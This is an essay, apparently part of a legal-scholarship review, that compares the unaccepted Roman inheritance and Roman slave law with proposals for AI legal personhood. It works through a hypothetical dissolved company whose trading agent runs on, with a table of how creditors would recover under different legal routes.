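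Suppose a factory uses a program to order parts. German lawyers generally treat each order as the factory's own declaration, even if nobody there knew of it. If the program had partial legal capacity, it could instead count as the factory's representative. Orders within its authority would bind the factory, but the factory could refuse to pay for orders outside it, as it could if an employee had placed them without authority. Section 179 of the German Civil Code then normally lets the seller claim against the representative, but the program has no money. Partial capacity would therefore help to decide whose contract it is, but the seller's claim against the program would be worthless unless the law also provided a fund or made somebody else liable.

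Not everyone accepts that capacity divides so easily. In a 2015 case about two chimpanzees, the New York judge Barbara Jaffe repeated the view that personhood is "all-or-nothing" for the purpose of establishing rights. In Italy, Claudio Scognamiglio, whom Jacinto cites, argues that the Civil Code's idea of partial capacity requires a human being. He seems right about the rule he is discussing, which makes guardians liable for people who cannot understand what they are doing. But other legal systems have used the idea more widely, as German law does with companies awaiting registration.

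In *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, Mocanu (2022) reworks the German proposal using the "bundle theory", according to which legal personhood is a collection of separate entitlements and burdens, so an entity can have more or less of it. She argues that partial capacity, understood this way, could also be useful outside Germany.

The bundle theory does not automatically lead to more legal persons. Visa Kurki, the Finnish legal philosopher best known for it, denies that a river can be one, because nobody can wrong it or hold it responsible, and it cannot exercise legal powers. The Roman estate would do somewhat better on these tests, since somebody could wrong it and it could owe debts, although it could not give orders. The theory describes such a mixture well, but it doesn't determine which capacities an AI system ought to have. To decide that, Mocanu still needs something like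 Schirmer's question about what the system is for.

Sylwia Wojtczak, a Polish legal theorist, also thinks that legal subjecthood comes in degrees, but in *Endowing Artificial Intelligence with Legal Subjectivity* (2021) she objects to basing AI's subjecthood on its likeness to animals or companies. Such arguments suggest a single ranking with human beings at the top, in which an entity gets more rights the more it resembles them. This criticism only partly applies to the inheritance, since nobody gave it rights for resembling a human being. But anyone who says that AI should have a few rights because an estate had them is still arguing from likeness, and has to explain why the likeness matters for each right.

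## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

### The slave in the shop

An inheritance cannot act, while an AI system can place orders, sign contracts and damage other people's property. In the shopkeeper's estate, the slave Stichus dealt with customers, which helps explain why lawyers mostly compare AI to slaves and not to the estate.

In *Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligence in the Light of the Concepts of Roman Law*, Rybin (2025) uses the slave as a model for what he calls a "quasi-subject". Russian policy defines AI as a set of technological solutions that imitates human cognitive functions, which makes it sound partly like an object and partly like a person. Slaves had a similar position. They were property, but their contracts created "natural" obligations. No court would enforce these obligations, but anyone who paid such a debt could not reclaim the money. A creditor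 could also sue the master, often only up to the value of the slave's *peculium*.

Rybin thinks producers should usually pay for the harm AI does because they control the technology more than its users do, and he compares this control to a master's power over a slave. The comparison is weak because a Roman creditor sued the master who was using the slave, not the dealer who had sold him. Dealers did have to disclose a slave's diseases and defects, and that rule is closer to modern product liability. Rybin also points out that "producer" could mean programmers, data suppliers and many others, and he leaves open who should answer for a "digital slave".

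Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, identify six remedies that creditors of a slave-run business had against the master. The master owed the whole debt if he had put the slave in charge of a ship or shop, or had authorised the particular deal. Otherwise the creditor might recover up to the value of the *peculium* or the master's gain from the deal, or share the slave's trading stock on equal terms with the master. Heine and Quintavalla suggest a similar mixture for AI, in which an owner might be liable without limit only for tasks he had assigned to the system.

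They still reject Roman law as a blueprint, because slaves could think and feel and could do far more than an AI system could alone. Rybin replies that some systems already far exceed ordinary human skills, and this part of their objection has certainly become weaker since 2023. The difference in feeling matters less for deciding who pays a supplier.

The comparison also faces a moral objection. Chesterman thinks long-discarded slave law makes a poor argument for anything. *Back to (for) the Future* (Deibel 2021) studies slave law to understand how the law could treat the same being as both a person and a thing, and does not offer its remedies as solutions. Choosing the unaccepted inheritance as the precedent doesn't avoid this objection, because much of what the estate gained came through its slaves.

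The inheritance and the slave are a better comparison for AI together than separately. Paulus discusses a shop manager who keeps trading after the owner has died and before anyone has accepted the inheritance (D.14.3.17.3). A customer who knows the owner is dead makes a contract with the manager. Paulus reports that Pomponius allowed the customer to sue the eventual heir, since nobody could blame the customer for dealing with a manager who was still running the business. People now worry about a very similar situation, with software in place of the manager.

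### When no heir is coming

Pomponius's customer gets paid because an heir eventually turns up. Nobody expects an heir to an AI system.

Leibo and colleagues worry about a program that outlives its owner. If the owner was a human being, the program and its money belong to his estate and pass to his heirs, even if they have never heard of it. Finding the program and proving who owned it may be difficult, but ordinary inheritance law applies. The problem is harder when the owner is a company that disappears, because a company has no heirs.

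Roman law also provided for inheritances that nobody accepted. The creditors could have the inheritance sold, and the treasury could claim property that nobody else took. A modern curator could likewise stop an abandoned program, pay its debts and hand over anything left, without waiting for a successor. A temporary status would not suit an AI system that somebody wants to run indefinitely, because it doesn't settle who should direct the system or replace its managers. A foundation would be a better model for such a system.

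*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) both consider agents that have outlived or lost contact with the people responsible for them. The first leaves their legal status to lawmakers, while the second proposes to stop them instead. An agent would have to check in regularly with its principal, the person or company it acts for. If it failed to check in, or if its credential expired, it would lose its authority, and participating systems would refuse to deal with it. This would prevent much of the trouble such agents could cause, but only where the other party checks credentials.

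### A company dissolves and its agent keeps trading

Suppose a small company trades electricity through an AI agent. The company dissolves, but nobody turns the agent off, and it still controls €200,000 in the company's bank account. It buys data and computing time for €50,000 on credit and uses them up. Then it sends a wrong command that cuts the power to a stranger's cold store, and a food wholesaler loses stock worth €300,000.

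This example assumes that the company left no other assets or debts, the software is worth nothing, nobody has insurance, legal proceedings are free, and no director or software maker has to pay. The claims then come to €350,000, so at least €150,000 must go unpaid.

In England, a dissolved company's property passes to the Crown, which does not take on the company's ordinary debts. The sellers and the wholesaler get nothing unless a court restores the company to the register. They normally have six years to apply for this. The law then treats the company as if it had never dissolved, much as acceptance made a Roman heir the owner from the date of death. In Germany, a court can appoint a liquidator if a company removed from the register turns out to have money.

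The sellers must still persuade the court that the agent's orders bound a company with no directors, and the wholesaler will usually have to show that somebody was at fault, perhaps the managers who left the agent running. If both succeed and share the money in proportion to their claims, each gets about 57 cents per euro claimed. If only the sellers succeed, they get their €50,000, the former shareholders get the remaining €150,000, and the wholesaler gets nothing.

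Under an estate-like status, a statute would keep the €200,000 together as a fund and make it liable for whatever the agent did. A court would appoint a curator to turn the agent off and pay the creditors. The creditors would not have to revive the company or prove anyone's fault. But the wholesaler would be better off because it no longer had to prove fault, and parliament could apply the same rule to a restored company.

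Copying Roman law exactly would be worse for the wholesaler. Under Pomponius's rule, an heir would owe the sellers their full €50,000. But when a slave had caused damage, the master could hand over the slave instead of paying, so the wholesaler would receive only a worthless program.

A foundation would help only if the company had set it up in advance and given it the €200,000 and its own managers. The foundation would then be the party to the contracts, so the company's disappearance would not affect the creditors.

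If the law allowed a claim against the asset itself, as it does against a ship, the court would seize whatever the agent controlled. Seizing the software would be useless here, so the claim would have to extend to the bank account. Under English maritime law, victims of a collision are paid before ordinary suppliers. Under the same ranking, the wholesaler would take all €200,000 and the sellers would get nothing.

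| Route | Claim is against | Sellers get | Wholesaler gets | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crown keeps the money | nobody | €0 | €0 | €350,000 |
| Restored company, both claims succeed | the company, up to €200,000 | €28,571 | €171,429 | €150,000 |
| Restored company, wholesaler cannot show fault | the company, up to €200,000 | €50,000 | €0 | €300,000 |
| Estate-like fund with a curator | the fund, up to €200,000 | €28,571 | €171,429 | €150,000 |
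| Foundation, liable without fault | the foundation, up to €200,000 | €28,571 | €171,429 | €150,000 |
| Claim against the asset, damage ranked first | the account, up to €200,000 | €0 | €200,000 | €150,000 |

### Whether liability rules are enough

The European Parliament decided in 2020 that AI needed no legal personality because the people behind it could be liable. Chesterman makes a similar point about contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most American states have adopted, already recognises contracts that software makes, without treating the software as a person.

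Uvarkin (2026), in *Автономия лица и автономность систем искусственного интеллекта*, discusses in particular trading robots, which follow a strategy that people have given them and which people can switch off. An AI person would need its own property, separate from that of the company running it, but companies already exist to keep property separate. He concludes that the new status would only let the people who really caused the harm escape liability. The dissolved company is a difficult case for this argument because the agent has outlived the legal person that was supposed to answer for it. Restoring the company largely solves this, but slowly, and only if a creditor learns which company it was.

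Liability law has gaps too. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers products placed on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Makers are liable for defects even if they were not at fault, and a court can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage if technical complexity makes proof too difficult. But only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes damage to property used solely for business, so the wholesaler cannot use it. Someone injured by the power cut could claim against the software's maker if the software was defective. If the maker no longer exists, the directive allows member states to compensate victims through special schemes.

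In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in other claims, including claims by businesses. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so the wholesaler still depends on national law.

Orts (2026), in *People and Persons*, would fill the gap by making producers and users of AI strictly liable, as the common law does with keepers of dangerous animals, and perhaps requiring them to carry insurance. The wholesaler could then claim the full €300,000 from the agent's maker without the law having to create a new legal person. This seems better for the wholesaler than any row of the table, provided the maker is solvent and within reach of a court.

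*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that holding people liable would not be enough, even if they were always solvent and easy to find, because AI agents will pursue goals in ways their principals cannot predict. It concludes that the law should also be able to hold the agents themselves accountable. Bertolini and Episcopo (2022), in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects*, object that a sanction is useless against a machine that does not fear it. But a sanction could work without fear if losing money would change what an agent does. The Roman inheritance offers no evidence on whether it would, because nobody ever tried to deter an estate.

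But Bertolini and Episcopo also think the Parliament went too far in ruling out personality for all AI. They point out that companies are useful even though lawyers could describe every company as a bundle of contracts. They would consider a narrow status for particular uses, such as registered trading software on capital markets, where that status might make transactions easier to trace. The example of the dissolved company gives them some support, because a registered fund would be easier to find and sue than a company that no longer exists.

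The American states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws denying personhood to AI, animals and natural features such as rivers. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property or managing companies, and would make their owners or users responsible for harm. Such laws would prevent an AI from owning a fund in its own name. They would probably not stop a court from freezing the trading agent's account or appointing someone to manage it, because neither step treats the agent as a person.

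### Who puts money into the fund

A dead person's estate begins with everything the person owned, whereas an AI system has only what somebody gives it or lets it keep. Whoever supplies the money has a reason to supply little. Jacinto worried that makers could direct victims to claim only against the machine, and Chesterman points out that the machine might own nothing.

Avila Negri (2021) adds in *Robot as Legal Person* that limited liability affects creditors very unequally. A bank can negotiate with a company over the risk, but people living below a mine cannot. In the electricity case, the data sellers could have demanded payment in advance, but the wholesaler did not know the agent existed.

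The Roman estate is a poor precedent for limiting liability, because an heir who accepted it normally became liable for all its debts. A developer who sets up a fund for an AI system, by contrast, wants to protect the rest of his property.

Supporters of a fund can reply that the law should require enough capital or insurance. If the law had required the electricity company to carry €300,000 of cover for damage to strangers, and the policy was still in force, the insurer would pay the wholesaler. The €200,000 would then pay the sellers in full and leave €150,000. This answers the most serious part of the objection, although somebody must still decide how much cover a particular system needs.

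The same reply weakens the case for making the AI a person. Bertolini and Episcopo note that human beings or companies would have to provide the AI's capital unless it earned fees, in which case its users would be paying. Insurance or a cap on damages could spread the cost in the same way.

To keep both the separate entity and the people behind it, Brensing (2026) proposes in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* that an AI system run an operating company owned by a holding company under human control. A court could seize the operating company's assets, and if that company dissolved, the holding company could still stop the agent. Brensing intends the holding company to bear the ultimate liability, but it too could run out of money, so it would need enough capital or insurance of its own.

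### Rights for the AI's own sake

All of this concerns people who deal with AI or suffer harm from it. The Roman jurists protected the estate for equally practical reasons, so the inheritance does not support granting AI rights for its own sake.

Someone who thinks AI may have interests could reply that the law should be ready before anyone knows for certain. Roman law did reserve an inheritance for an unborn child, for the child's own benefit. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it relies entirely on the example of the unborn child. It also requires some reason to think that an AI system could one day benefit from what the law had reserved for it.

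Leibo and colleagues use a different precedent for duties owed to an AI, the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017 and which local Māori regard as an ancestor. They imagine a family that talks for decades to an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages, and comes to feel a duty to look after it. The AI may seem to sustain the grandmother's role as a Roman estate sustained the role of the deceased, but the estate did so to let somebody collect debts owed to the deceased, pay the creditors and inherit what was left.
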